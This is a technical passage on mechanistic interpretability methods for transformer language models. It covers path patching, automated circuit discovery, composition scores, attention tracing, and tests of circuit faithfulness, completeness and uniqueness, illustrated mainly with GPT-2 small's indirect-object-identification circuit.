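A connection can look unimportant in path patching even though the receiver depends on the sender. For example, information from the induction heads affects which "John" the name movers attend to less, but it travels through the S-inhibition heads. A test of the direct path from an induction head to a name mover blocks that route. Finding such chains requires working backwards one link at a time, as Wang and colleagues did.

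Compensation is also a problem in step 4, because the layers after the receiver recompute their outputs. If patching the query makes head 9.9 copy the wrong name, suppression heads and backup heads may partly restore the correct name's lead. A small change in the logit difference can therefore hide a large change in the receiver. Recording the receiver's attention pattern as well avoids this problem.

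Effects through different channels can also cancel out. Wang and colleagues found that duplicate-token heads 0.1 and 3.0 have opposite effects on the answer through the S-inhibition heads' keys and through their values. Ablating one of these heads, or patching both channels together, would measure only the net effect. Searching through the keys also identified heads 0.10, 5.8 and 5.9, which the search through values had missed.

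The choice of the new sentence matters as much here as in activation patching, because the test changes only the information that differs between the two sentences. A negative result therefore rules out only a direct effect of that information through the tested channel.

### Searching all the connections

Repeating steps 3 and 4 for all 28,512 possible head-to-head connections in GPT-2 small would take about 57,000 runs for each pair of sentences, even excluding connections that involve MLPs. Researchers have therefore automated the search and replaced some of the runs with estimates.

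Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023) introduced ACDC in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*. The algorithm is a greedy search of the kind that Chen and colleagues studied, and it works backwards from the output. A connection stays corrupted if corrupting it changes the output by less than a chosen threshold. Each test is a real intervention, but the algorithm tests each connection only once, with earlier corruptions still in place, so the result can depend on the order of the search.

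Edge attribution patching, which Syed, Rager and Conmy describe in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, avoids running the separate interventions. If *m* is the output measure, *z* the sender's output and *x* the receiver's input, the estimated effect of replacing *z* with its value *z′* on the other text is

$$\text{effect} \approx (z' - z)^\top \frac{\partial m}{\partial x}$$

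Running the model once on each text gives *z* and *z′* for all the senders, and one backward pass gives the gradients for all the receivers. The approximation treats the model as linear between *z* and *z′*.

Gradient estimates of one head's effect on another can be badly wrong for attention weights. Suppose head 9.9 divides its attention between "Mary" and "John", and head 8.6 accounts for the whole difference of 4 between their attention scores. The weight on "Mary" is then 0.98. Removing the signal from 8.6 makes the scores equal and lowers the weight to 0.50, a drop of 0.48. The gradient at the starting point predicts a drop of only 0.07, because attention weights close to 1 hardly respond to small changes in the scores.

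The integrated-gradient form averages the gradient over several points between the two texts. In this example, five evenly spaced points are enough to give the correct drop of 0.48. The usual version moves the input embeddings gradually from one text to the other, so every component changes. This removes much of the error from saturated attention, but the score no longer estimates the effect of changing only the connection of interest.

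In the toy transformer with AND and OR functions, the ordinary gradient with both heads present gives each input of the AND a score of 1 and each input of the OR a score of 0. The integrated gradient, which averages the gradients as both inputs rise from 0 to 1, gives every input a score of ½. It therefore detects both inputs of the OR but can't distinguish the two functions.

A high score from either gradient method is best treated as a prediction of what path patching would show, and testing the top few dozen connections with path patching takes little compute. A low score is weaker evidence, especially if it comes from a single gradient taken where the receiver is saturated.

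Exact path patching also measures each path only with all the other paths intact. *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution* (Liu, Ganguli and colleagues, 2026) points out that each of *k* paths can be measured in 2^(k−1) settings, depending on which of the others the experimenter also patches. The paper instead extends integrated gradients to whole paths. Its method multiplies the derivatives along each path from input to output and averages the product as the input moves from a baseline to its actual value. The contributions of all the paths then add up exactly to the change in the output.

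Measuring the contributions of individual paths can reveal paths that cancel. In a small network for recognising handwritten digits, Liu and colleagues examined a first-layer neuron that was very active on images of the digit 3 but contributed little to the score for "3". The paths from that neuron to the output had large positive and negative contributions that nearly cancelled, so measuring only the neuron's total effect would not have revealed them. They tested the method on image classifiers and a model of the mouse retina. It is still unclear whether the method remains practical for the attention layers of a language model.

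### Composition scores

The weights can show which connections are possible before anyone runs the model on a prompt. Two matrices summarise a head. W_OV turns what the head reads at one position into what it writes at another. W_QK takes the vectors at two positions and gives the attention score between them. Elhage and colleagues measured how well an earlier head's writing matches a later head's reading with a composition score:

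$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F}$$

W is the earlier head's W_OV. R comes from the later head and is the transpose of W_QK for the query channel, W_QK for the key channel, and W_OV for the value channel. The norm ‖·‖_F is the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries.

In *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang proves that C² is a weighted average of the squared cosines between the directions the earlier head writes to and the directions the later head reads from. Directions that carry more of either matrix's strength get more weight. If the two sets of directions are randomly oriented relative to each other, the expected C² is one over the width of the residual stream, or 1/768 in GPT-2 small.

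Because the score is an average, it can miss a connection that runs through only a few directions. Suppose a head writes equally strongly to 64 directions and a later head reads equally strongly from 64 directions. If they share exactly one direction and all the others are at right angles, C² is 1/4096, less than a fifth of the chance level, even though the shared direction could carry everything the later head uses from the earlier one.

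This possibility matters for the IOI circuit. *Talking Heads* (2024), by Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, applied the score to connections that Wang and colleagues had traced with path patching, from duplicate-token head 3.0 to the values of S-inhibition head 7.9, and from 7.9 to the queries of name mover 9.9. They decomposed the weights into separate directions and found that one or two dimensions carried the signals. Intervening on those dimensions could change the model's behaviour. The same approach did not find a comparably low-dimensional signal for key composition.

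A high composition score means the later head would respond unusually strongly to the kinds of output the earlier head can produce. It doesn't show that the earlier head produces such an output on a given prompt, or that the later head attends to the position where it would appear. A low score means the two matrices are poorly aligned overall, but the earlier head could still affect the later one through a narrow channel, or indirectly through an MLP or another head.

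### Groups of heads from the communication map

Most head pairs in a trained model are far from the random baseline. In GPT-2 small, 55% of connections through keys score at least two standard deviations above chance, and 34% score at least two below. For values, 25% are above and 65% below. At initialisation, only about 2–3% of pairs are that far from chance on either side, so training produces these patterns. Because so many pairs differ from chance, a score above chance is weak evidence that a particular connection matters.

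Wang therefore compared each connection with others that use the same channel and span the same number of layers. In this comparison, 1,051 connections stood out, at a threshold meant to keep false discoveries to no more than about 5%. These connections formed a network of heads, which a standard algorithm for finding densely connected groups divided into five groups.

In all ten repetitions of the grouping, one group of 30 heads contained all five induction heads and two of the three IOI name movers. Previous-token head 4.11 had the strongest key connection to every induction head. Because the map uses no prompts and no information about what any head does, these results are good evidence that the weights reflect how the induction circuit is connected.

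To test the group, Wang used sequences of 128 random tokens followed by an exact copy. A model that can copy from context predicts the second half much better than the first, and the difference in average loss is the induction gain. He replaced the outputs of all 30 heads with their averages, then compared the result with that of doing the same to five random sets of 30 heads, each with as many heads in each layer as the original group.

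| Heads ablated in GPT-2 small | Share of the induction gain lost |
|---|---|
| All 30 heads in the group | 94.7% |
| The five induction heads | 60.8% |
| Random sets of 30, matched by layer (median) | 1.9% |

The experiment gave similar results in six models with up to 2.8 billion parameters. Wang also measured the loss on ordinary text to check for general damage.

The contrast between 94.7% and 1.9% is weaker evidence for the grouping than it seems, because the group contains all the induction heads and a random set will usually miss most of them. The additional 33.9 percentage points from the other 25 heads are more interesting. Wang interprets these heads as redundant parts of the induction mechanism that tests of single heads miss.

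That may be right, but the random sets show only what happens when most of the induction heads are intact. With the five induction heads ablated, ablating 25 random heads might do far more damage than in the intact model. A fairer comparison would be to ablate the five induction heads together with 25 random heads from the same layers as the rest of the group. The difference between that result and 94.7% would be the extra damage attributable to the grouping.

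The ablation also tests the heads in the group, not the connections that define it. A group can be important because it contains important heads, even if many of its strongest connections are unused during copying. Path patching would test the map more directly, by comparing a sample of strong connections within the group with weak connections between equally important heads.

He also used the weights to look for directions in the residual stream that many heads share. Removing two of them from GPT-2 small eliminated 92.3% of the induction gain, compared with 0.2% for two random directions. He chose these two because they align much more closely with the model's position embeddings than with its token embeddings, which makes sense for a task that depends on where tokens occur.

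However, removing a shared direction affects every component that uses it, so it can't identify a sender and receiver. It also raised the loss on ordinary text by 1.6 nats, which multiplies the model's perplexity (roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing among) by about five. In the three Pythia models, the loss rose by 8.1 to 9.7 nats, enough to make them useless for ordinary text, so their results don't show that the directions are specific to copying.

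### Tracing the signal on a particular prompt

Franco and Crovella (2024), in *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing*, combine the weights with the activations from a single run. Singular value decomposition splits a head's W_QK into 64 pairs of directions, *u* and *v*, each with a strength σ. Leaving out bias terms, the attention score between positions *i* and *j* is then a sum of 64 parts:

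$$\text{score}_{ij} = \sum_{k} \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

On a given prompt, a few parts usually account for the score. Franco and Crovella set aside the largest collection of parts that adds up to zero or less and keep the rest, usually 20 or fewer and often only two or three. They then measure how much each earlier head wrote in the remaining directions. If an earlier head contributed a lot and attended mainly to one token, they repeat the process for that head.

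Before filtering, with all 64 directions included, many earlier heads seemed to contribute to name movers 9.9 and 10.0, and the known senders didn't stand out. After filtering, S-inhibition head 8.6 was prominent for both name movers, and 7.3 and 7.9 also appeared for 9.9. The number of directions a head used varied with its task. Head 4.11 mostly used one to find the previous token, while duplicate-token head 3.0 used many, presumably because recognising a repeated token requires comparing most of its features.

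They traced the circuit back from the three name movers on 256 IOI prompts. The most frequent connections involved 21 heads, of which 11 were in the known circuit. Because a trace that starts at the name movers can't reach later heads, only 16 of the 26 known heads could have appeared. Precision was therefore 11/21 (0.52) and recall was 11/16 (0.69). Some of the ten extra heads may be circuit members that the original study missed. Both measures are based on heads, so they don't show how many of the traced connections were correct.

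Franco and Crovella therefore intervened on individual connections. They subtracted the sender's signal at the receiver's input, or added it a second time, and compared the effects with those of changes along directions the receiver wasn't using. The interventions were small, typically changing the length of the stream vector by less than 1%. For most of the connections they tested, removing the signal lowered performance and boosting it raised performance.

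Some connections into name mover 9.6 were exceptions. Removing the signal lowered the head's attention score, as the trace predicted, but improved the answer, so the sender did affect the receiver but in a way that hurt the task. The researchers also found that the effects of removing parallel connections often add, while those of removing connections in series often don't, which fits the simple arrangements of heads described earlier.

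A large traced signal shows that the sender contributed to the receiver's attention score on that prompt. Because the method doesn't compare the prompt with a second text, it can't distinguish information about the prompt from a constant that the sender writes on every prompt. It also leaves out MLPs, contributions that lower the score, and heads that spread their attention over several tokens, so a missing connection is weak evidence of independence. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) presents a later method, ACC++, that also uses the directions of W_QK but includes MLPs and token embeddings as possible senders.

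### What information a head matches on

Knowing that one head affects another's attention still leaves open what information the receiver is looking for. Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, address this with the features that a sparse autoencoder finds in the residual stream. If *f* is a feature active at the query position with strength *a*, and *g* a feature active at the key position with strength *b*, the attention score is

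$$\text{score} = \sum_{f,g} a_f\, b_g\; f^\top W_{QK}\, g + \text{bias and error terms}$$

Each term in the sum corresponds to one pair of features, so sorting the terms by size shows what the head matches on. The method also calculates how much each head contributes to the connection between features at different positions, which identifies the heads whose attention needs explaining.

Anthropic had already built attribution graphs, which trace how features affect one another on a prompt. Those graphs held attention patterns fixed, so they could show that information moved from one token to another but not why a head attended to the source token. For example, when Claude 3.5 Haiku completed "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally", the graph showed only that the completion came from the earlier "Sally".

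The new method showed that the relevant heads attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. Other heads had already copied to the position of "Sally" the information that "Aunt" came before it. To test this, Kamath and colleagues suppressed the features for names of aunts and uncles, but only in the chosen heads' calculation of where to attend. The model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted common names for aunts instead.

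They had to intervene on roughly 3–10% of the model's heads to get this effect. When they froze the attention patterns of the other heads, they needed fewer than half as many, which suggests that other heads were compensating. Suppressing the feature for a single head might therefore have had little effect on the answer even if that head used it.

In another example, the model had to say whether a banana is yellow. Some heads attended to "banana" when the stated colour was plausible, and others attended to it when the colour was wrong. Replacing a "yellow" feature with a "red" one in the queries of these heads shifted their attention and changed the answer from "Yes" to "No".

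Changing "No" to "Yes" took stronger interventions on the heads for plausible statements. Kamath and colleagues suggest that several of these heads might each check a different aspect of the statement, with the model answering "Yes" only if every check passes. This would be AND-type joint computation. However, heads whose effects add would give the same result if the model started with a larger lead for "No". Measuring the logits with one head changed at a time, then with several changed together, would help distinguish these explanations.

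A large term in the sum shows that a pair of features raises the head's attention score on that prompt, and the intervention shows that the answer depends on it. Neither result identifies the head that wrote the feature. Finding that head requires tracing the feature back through earlier layers and checking which heads carry it.

The method fails mostly because of what the features leave out. The error terms contain what the autoencoder can't reconstruct, and if they are large, they may contain the real match. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the heads' attention depended on a "correct answer" feature, but error terms obscured how the model had computed which answer was correct. The formula also explains one attention score at a time, although how much a head attends to one position depends on the scores at the others too. A head might attend to "Sally"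 mainly because another name had a low score.

Earlier attribution graphs had another problem because they replaced the model's MLPs with transcoders, which are networks trained to imitate the MLPs using interpretable features. A transcoder can get the right output in a different way from the MLP it replaces, so a connection in the replacement model may not exist in the original. Kamath and colleagues avoid this by decomposing the original model's residual stream at every layer, but their estimates of what happens inside the MLPs apply only near the prompt being studied. Interventions on the original model are necessary in either case.

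### When two heads feed a third component

Two heads can also compute jointly without either reading the other, if a later component combines their outputs. Attention scores are a natural place for this to happen. Suppose head A writes the vector *a* at the position of a later head's query, and head B writes *b* at the position of its key. If *q* and *k* are the rest of the stream at those positions, the later head's attention score is

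$$(q+a)^\top W_{QK}(k+b) = q^\top W_{QK}k + a^\top W_{QK}k + q^\top W_{QK}b + a^\top W_{QK}b$$

The last term disappears if either head is missing. If the normalisation divisors stay fixed, it equals the presence interaction between A and B in that attention score. If A and B affect only the values and the attention pattern stays the same, their contributions to the later head's output add.

A small change to path patching can test for such a combination. The experimenter repeats step 3 with A's output replaced, then B's, then both, and records the later component's attention score or output each time. Together with the original run, these results cover the same four conditions as a joint ablation, but they measure the interaction at a specific component, before any other head can compensate.

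This would be a good test of heads 22.9 and 22.3 in Gemma, which Jain and colleagues called cooperative. These two could first interact at the MLP in layer 22, and then at the heads and MLPs in later layers. If the changes at each of these components add, the extra damage probably comes from the output measure or from compensation. If they don't add at a particular component, and patching that component's input also changes the model's answer, that would be direct evidence of where the two heads' outputs combine.

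## Testing a proposed circuit as a whole

Path patching can show that one head uses another's output, but a proposed circuit is a claim about many heads at once. It also implies that the heads outside the circuit matter little for the task. Wang and colleagues tested both parts of this claim for the IOI circuit using three criteria: faithfulness, completeness and minimality.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

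Let M be the full model and C the circuit. F(M) is the model's average logit difference, and F(C) is the same average with every head outside the circuit mean-ablated. C \ K and M \ K are the circuit and the model with the heads in K also ablated.

A circuit is faithful if it performs the task about as well as the full model, so that this gap is small:

$$|F(M) - F(C)|$$

The gap between the score of the 26-head IOI circuit and the full model's score of 3.56 is 0.46, or 13%. Wang and colleagues compared this circuit with a naive one of 13 heads, which omits the backup heads, the suppressing heads and a few others. The naive circuit's gap is 0.1, so it reproduces the model's score more closely than the full circuit does. The omitted heads push the answer in opposite directions, and their effects presumably cancel. Judging circuits by faithfulness alone would therefore favour the naive circuit,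 which lacks the pairs of heads that interact most strongly.

Completeness requires the circuit and the model to stay similar when the experimenter damages both in the same way. For every set K of heads in the circuit, this gap should be small:

$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

The naive circuit fails when K is the three name movers, because the model has backup heads and the naive circuit doesn't.

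Completeness also limits how far the circuit's interactions can differ from the model's. If e(K) is F(M \ K) − F(C \ K), the definition of the damage interaction gives

$$I_M(AB) - I_C(AB) = e(A) + e(B) - e(AB) - e(\varnothing)$$

If no gap is larger than 0.1, the two interactions differ by at most 0.4. A list of interacting pairs, however, doesn't have to reproduce the interactions when the listed heads run on their own.

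The IOI circuit has 2²⁶ subsets, about 67 million, so Wang and colleagues tested only a sample. The gaps were small for random subsets and for whole groups such as the name movers. They then built sets greedily, adding heads to make the gap as large as possible, and found gaps of up to 3.09, which is 87% of the model's normal logit difference. These sets mixed heads from several groups and had no obvious interpretation. The same search produced similarly large gaps for the naive circuit. The IOI circuit is therefore incomplete by its discoverers' own standard, and it is still unclear what is missing.

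Minimality concerns heads that don't belong. For each head *v* in the circuit, there should be some set K of other heads for which this score is large:

$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

The set K makes the effect of heads with substitutes visible, and the absolute value means the test also counts heads that harm task performance. Suppressing head 10.7, for example, has a minimality score of 0.94 when K consists of the other suppressing head, 11.10. Every head in the IOI circuit scored at least 1% of the model's logit difference, which is a low threshold because the experimenters could choose K separately for each head.

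The minimality test adds little once two heads have shown super-additive damage within the circuit. If K, the set of heads removed before *v*, contains only *v*'s partner, the score equals |D(*v*) + I|, where D(*v*) is the damage from ablating *v* alone and I is the interaction between the two heads, both measured within the circuit. The interaction that put the pair on the list can therefore be enough for both heads to pass the test.

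### Cheaper tests and statistical tests

Some researchers define completeness differently. They remove the whole circuit from the model and check that the model can no longer do the task, which takes one ablation instead of millions. Chen and colleagues use this definition and work out which gate inputs a circuit must contain, at minimum, to be faithful or to pass the removal test. A faithful circuit needs every input of an AND gate but only one input of each OR gate. A circuit that passes the removal test needs every input of an OR gate but only one input of each AND gate. Both tests require every input of an ADDER gate.

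The removal test can miss backup heads. Suppose the experimenter removes the naive IOI circuit, including the S-inhibition heads. If the backup heads depend on the S-inhibition heads to find the right name, as the name movers do, the model will fail even though its backup heads are still there, and the naive circuit will pass the test. Removing only the name movers from both the circuit and the model would show that the circuit lacks the backup heads.

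Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, turn the criteria into statistical tests. Their equivalence test checks whether the circuit and the full model are equally likely to outperform each other on a prompt. To test independence, they knock out the circuit and check whether the remaining model's performance is statistically related to the full model's. If it is, the rest of the model still holds information relevant to the task. To test minimality, they look for connections whose removal doesn't significantly change the circuit's performance, correcting for the number of connections tested.

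The independence test is more sensitive than the average score after removal. A damaged model might get nearly every prompt wrong and still score slightly higher on prompts where the full model does well. The equivalence test is easier to pass by accident. If a circuit beats the model by 3 logits on half the prompts and loses by 3 on the others, each outperforms the other half the time and their averages match. Comparing the two scores prompt by prompt would reveal the difference.

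### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing tests a hypothesis about what the circuit's components compute, while the tests above check which heads or connections belong in the circuit. The experimenter states what each activation depends on, then replaces every activation with its value on another text that is equivalent under the hypothesis. For instance, if the hypothesis is that a head responds only to the previous token, its output can come from any text with the same previous token. Parts that are irrelevant under the hypothesis can take their values from an unrelated text. If the hypothesis is right, the model should perform about as well as before.

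The usual score is the share of the lost performance that the hypothesis recovers:

$$\text{recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{ablated}} - L_{\text{original}}}$$

Here L is the average loss, and "ablated" means that the heads under study get their outputs from an unrelated text.

Researchers applied the method to two induction heads in an attention-only model with two layers of eight heads. They measured the model's loss at positions in ordinary text where the last token made induction likely to help. The loss was 0.160, and it rose to 0.213 when they replaced the induction heads' outputs with outputs from another text. The hypothesis had to account for this increase of 0.053.

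They started with the standard account, in which the keys come from the previous-token head, and the queries and values come directly from the token embeddings. The table gives the share recovered when they scrubbed each channel alone and all three together.

| Hypothesis | Queries | Keys | Values | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Also include the first-layer heads' average attention to the current and previous tokens | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
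| Let queries and keys use the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Also leave the previous-token head and three heads that attend to copies of the current token unscrubbed | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
| As in the third row, but in the queries treat those three heads as if they attended only to the current token | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |

The standard account identifies the right heads but explains only about a third of what the induction heads contribute. Ablation alone would not have shown this, because removing the previous-token head or the induction heads hurts performance whether the queries use one token or three.

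The scrubs also interact. Under the standard account, the separate scrubs lose 49%, 21% and 10%, a total of 80%, but scrubbing all three together loses only 65%. One would expect this when queries and keys have to match before the head can copy the right value. In the fourth row, the separate losses are much smaller, and their sum of 8% is close to the joint loss of 9%.

A higher score doesn't always mean a better explanation. The fourth hypothesis recovers more than the fifth because it leaves several heads intact, so it makes fewer claims that could fail. A hypothesis that left everything intact would recover 100%. Errors can also cancel across prompts in the average loss, which is another reason to compare individual prompts.

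For a pair of heads, causal scrubbing complements ablation. Suppose the claim is that head B's keys depend only on head A's output. Ablating A tests whether A is necessary for B, and scrubbing all the other inputs to B's keys tests whether A's output is sufficient.

### Interchange interventions

When the hypothesis is an algorithm with named variables, the experimenter can test whether particular heads carry those variables. An interchange intervention uses two texts, a base and a source:

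1. Run the source text and store the outputs of the heads that supposedly carry the variable.
2. Run the base text with those outputs in place of the heads' own.
3. Work out what the algorithm would answer on the base text if that one variable had its value from the source.
4. Compare the two answers.

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the answers agree. An accuracy of 1 means the model gives the answer the algorithm predicts on every pair.

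Wang and colleagues ran this kind of experiment when they replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs, although they reported average logit differences instead of an accuracy. The two variables were the repeated name and the position where it first occurred. The table gives the average for each combination.

| Repeated name in the source sentence | First occurrence in the same position | First occurrence in the other name's position |
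|---|---|---|
| The same name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| An unrelated name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name from the base sentence | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Changing both variables nearly reverses the model's preference. In a related test, using source sentences with a longer opening but the same distance between the two occurrences changed the logit difference only from 3.56 to 3.57. The heads therefore seem to carry relative position rather than position counted from the start of the text.

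The middle value in the right-hand column is the best evidence of joint computation. The base might be "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the source "When Bob and Alice went to the store, Bob gave a drink to". In the source, the repeated name is the first of the two. If the name movers combine that position with the names in the base, they should avoid "Mary" and favour "John". The model favours "John" by 1.96 logits on average over such pairs. Since "John" is the wrong answer to the base sentence and doesn't occur in the source, this preference can only come from combining the position in the source with the names in the base.

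Ablation doesn't give such a specific prediction. If the S-inhibition heads were merely important, removing their information should weaken the preference for "Mary", perhaps to zero, but there would be no reason to expect a strong preference for "John". The experimenter can apply the same test to two heads, A and B, that supposedly carry different variables by replacing A's output alone, B's alone, and both, using sources for which the algorithm predicts different answers.

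An algorithm also makes predictions that can be tested without intervening on the model. If the model relies on finding the repeated name, it should make more errors when both names occur twice. Wang and colleagues inserted an extra sentence about Mary between the trip to the store and the sentence in which John gives something away. GPT-2 small then gave the wrong name a higher probability 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When the extra sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%, so adding a sentence did not by itself cause the errors. This result supports the algorithm without depending on any replacement value. But Wang and colleagues acknowledge that someone could easily have thought of these sentences without knowing the circuit.

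### Heads that every task needs

A head can pass most of these tests on one task because the model needs it for every task. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) looked for this problem in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were two-digit addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about colours in a passage, and two sets of science exam questions.

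The integrated-gradient form of edge attribution patching scored every attention head and MLP block on 1,000 prompts per task. The highest-scoring 10% of these components on a prompt formed that prompt's circuit, and the task's circuit contained the components that appeared in at least half of the prompt circuits. The circuits were consistent across prompts, with the task's circuit covering 88.6% of a single prompt's circuit in the median case.

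To measure specificity, they ablated each task's circuit and tested the model on all six tasks. If Δ(A, B) is the fall in accuracy on task A after ablating the circuit for task B, the specificity gap is

$$\text{gap}(A) = \Delta(A, A) - \text{average of } \Delta(A, B) \text{ over the other tasks } B$$

On average, ablating a task's own circuit hurt performance 0.7 percentage points more than ablating another task's circuit did. Ablating the Boolean logic circuit, for instance, typically hurt another task about as much as ablating that task's own circuit. With a different scoring method, relevance patching, the gap was 5.4 points. Circuits made of individual MLP neurons were much more specific, with gaps of 29.4 and 26.8 points, but they covered only about 4% of a single prompt's circuit.

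The small gap for whole components is weaker evidence about attention heads than about MLPs, because in the two Gemma models the circuits from the first method are more than 90% MLP blocks. In Gemma 2 2B, a typical prompt's circuit has about 22 of the model's 26 MLP blocks, and a model without most of its MLPs would probably fail at any task. Repeating the comparison with only the attention heads ablated would show how specific the heads are.

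Li and Subramani looked at the three attention heads shared by all six circuits in Llama 3.2 3B. The circuits also share 14 MLP blocks, for a total of 17 common components. The table gives each head's average share of attention from the final position, based on 16 prompts per task.

| Head | Beginning-of-text marker | Body of the prompt | Final token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.10 | 76% | 10% | 2% |
| 9.21 | 42% | 39% | 14% |
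| 15.18 | 14% | 74% | 2% |

Head 4.10 is an attention sink, a head that puts most of its attention on the first token regardless of the text. Head 15.18 attends to the content of the prompt more than 99.9% of the model's heads do. For addition problems, it puts 34% of its attention on the digits, and for IOI sentences, it puts 47% on the names. Head 9.21 attends strongly to the answer labels in the multiple-choice prompts. Heads 9.21 and 15.18 look like general-purpose heads for finding relevant tokens, but attention patterns alone don't show what they copy or how later components use it.

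A general-purpose attention head can seem to belong to one task's circuit. Suppose the right answer leads by 3 logits, ablating one such head, G, cuts the lead by 2 on any task, and ablating name mover A cuts it by 2 on IOI. Ablating either head leaves a lead of 1, so the answer stays right, but ablating both makes the lead −1, so the answer is wrong. The joint damage to accuracy is therefore super-additive. G is also necessary for a faithful circuit and easily passes the minimality test. But G would show the same interaction on addition with a head that matters only for addition, so the result doesn't tie G specifically to the IOI circuit.

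Repeating the joint ablation on unrelated tasks, with G paired with heads that matter for those tasks, would detect this. For an attention sink such as 4.10, comparing zero and mean ablation would also help. A sink may write almost the same vector on every prompt. Zero ablation would then remove a constant that later layers depend on, while mean ablation would leave the head's output nearly unchanged. Li and Subramani found very similar results with both methods for whole circuits, but that may not hold for a single head.

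Consistency across prompts doesn't solve the problem either, because a stable set of high-scoring components can exist before the model can do the task. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model, the circuits were most consistent during the first 32 billion tokens of training, when accuracy on most of the tasks was still near chance.

Li and Subramani mention earlier work which found that the IOI circuit in GPT-2 medium shares 78% of its heads with the circuit for a task about coloured objects. The two tasks are similar enough that a shared algorithm seems plausible, but the 78% is little evidence for one until it is compared with the overlap between the IOI circuit and circuits for unrelated tasks.

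### Removing a circuit and searching for another

If a circuit is the only way the model does a task, a second search should find nothing once the circuit is removed. Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle (2026), in *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models*, ran this test on animacy, the distinction between living agents and things. After "The bridge was inspected by the", a model should favour a word such as "engineer", and after "The bridge was flooded by the", a word such as "storm". They measured the average logit of over 400 nouns for people minus the average for a similar number of nouns for things.

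They searched for circuits in four models by ranking connections, again with integrated gradients. To test a circuit, they ran the model on the sentence with the inanimate verb and restored the circuit's connections from the sentence with the animate verb. Their version of faithfulness is the share of the difference that this recovers:

$$\frac{m_{\text{patched}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}{m_{\text{clean}} - m_{\text{corrupt}}}$$

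The smallest circuits that reached 85% contained 1.74% of the ranked connections in Qwen 3 4B and 7% to 13% in the other models. Corrupting just the top 20 connections lowered faithfulness below 0.1 in all four models. No other tested set of 20 brought it below 0.58.

Punzo and colleagues then removed the circuit and repeated the search on the remaining connections. The best replacement had a faithfulness below 0.0005 in every model. They also repeated the search after removing only the top 20 connections:

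| Model | Full model with the top 20 connections corrupted | Best replacement circuit without those 20 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.014 | 0.024 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.056 | 0.056 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 0.015 | 0.016 |

Punzo and colleagues conclude that there is no strong, compact backup circuit. However, the second search adds little evidence beyond the ablation. With the top 20 connections removed, the entire remaining model recovers almost nothing, so a search for a smaller circuit within it was unlikely to succeed.

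The removed connections may also carry information that any backup would need. The connection from the token embeddings to the first MLP has one of the highest scores in these models. If it carries most of the information about the verb, cutting it would disable every later mechanism that uses the verb, including duplicates. A test for duplicates would have to leave the early connections intact and remove only the later part of the circuit. Similarly, the backup heads in the IOI circuit became visible after researchers removed the name movers but left the heads that supply them with information.

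Punzo and colleagues acknowledge that the test can't rule out redundancy spread over many connections, or a backup that appears with other data or another measure. Their circuits also depended on the setting. When they changed the opening phrases and switched the expected answers to proper names, the circuits' accuracy ranged from 5% to 52%, while the full models scored 84% to 94%. Circuits found directly for proper names shared about 40% to 70% of their connections with the original ones. The original circuits seem to be one part of how these models handle animacy.

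### Several circuits can pass the same tests

Even a circuit that passes every available test may not be the only one. Méloux and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied this in small networks trained on toy tasks, where they could list and test every candidate explanation. They found that

- several different circuits reproduced the network's behaviour with zero error;
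- a single circuit had several valid interpretations;
- several algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1;
- a single algorithm could match several different subspaces of the network equally well.

Statisticians call a model identifiable if the data and the assumptions determine its parameters uniquely. The usual tests don't make a circuit explanation identifiable in this sense.

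OR gates alone can produce many circuits. Chen and colleagues found that the smallest faithful circuit keeps any one input of each OR gate, so ten OR gates with two inputs each give 2¹⁰ = 1,024 equally small and equally faithful circuits. These circuits don't really conflict, because the model has all the routes and each circuit shows some of them. Testing completeness on subsets would favour the larger circuit that includes every route.

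Different interpretations of the same circuit are harder to tell apart. XOR, for example, can be written as "A or B, but not both" or as "A without B, or B without A". The two descriptions give the same output for every input but use different intermediate variables. Interchange interventions can distinguish them if the experimenter decides in advance which heads carry which variable. If the experimenter can instead search for a direction that fits, they might find one for each description.

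Some definitions of a circuit require its members to be interchangeable. In *K-MSHC*, Chowdhary, Chin and Chakrabarty (2025) remove a set of heads and require that restoring any K of them brings back a chosen share of the lost performance. They used K = 10 and a share of one quarter in experiments on a Gemma model with 9 billion parameters. If restoring any ten heads is enough, we can't tell from membership whether two particular heads use each other's output. They measure performance by how well a simple classifier can read the answer from the last layer, and a classifier can do this well even when the model doesn't use that information.

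The choice of search method matters in full-sized models too. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components they share divided by the number that appear in either. For the same task, the circuits from their two scoring methods had an overlap of 0.23. For two different tasks, the circuits from the integrated-gradient method had an overlap of 0.56. The scoring method therefore affected the circuit more than the task did.

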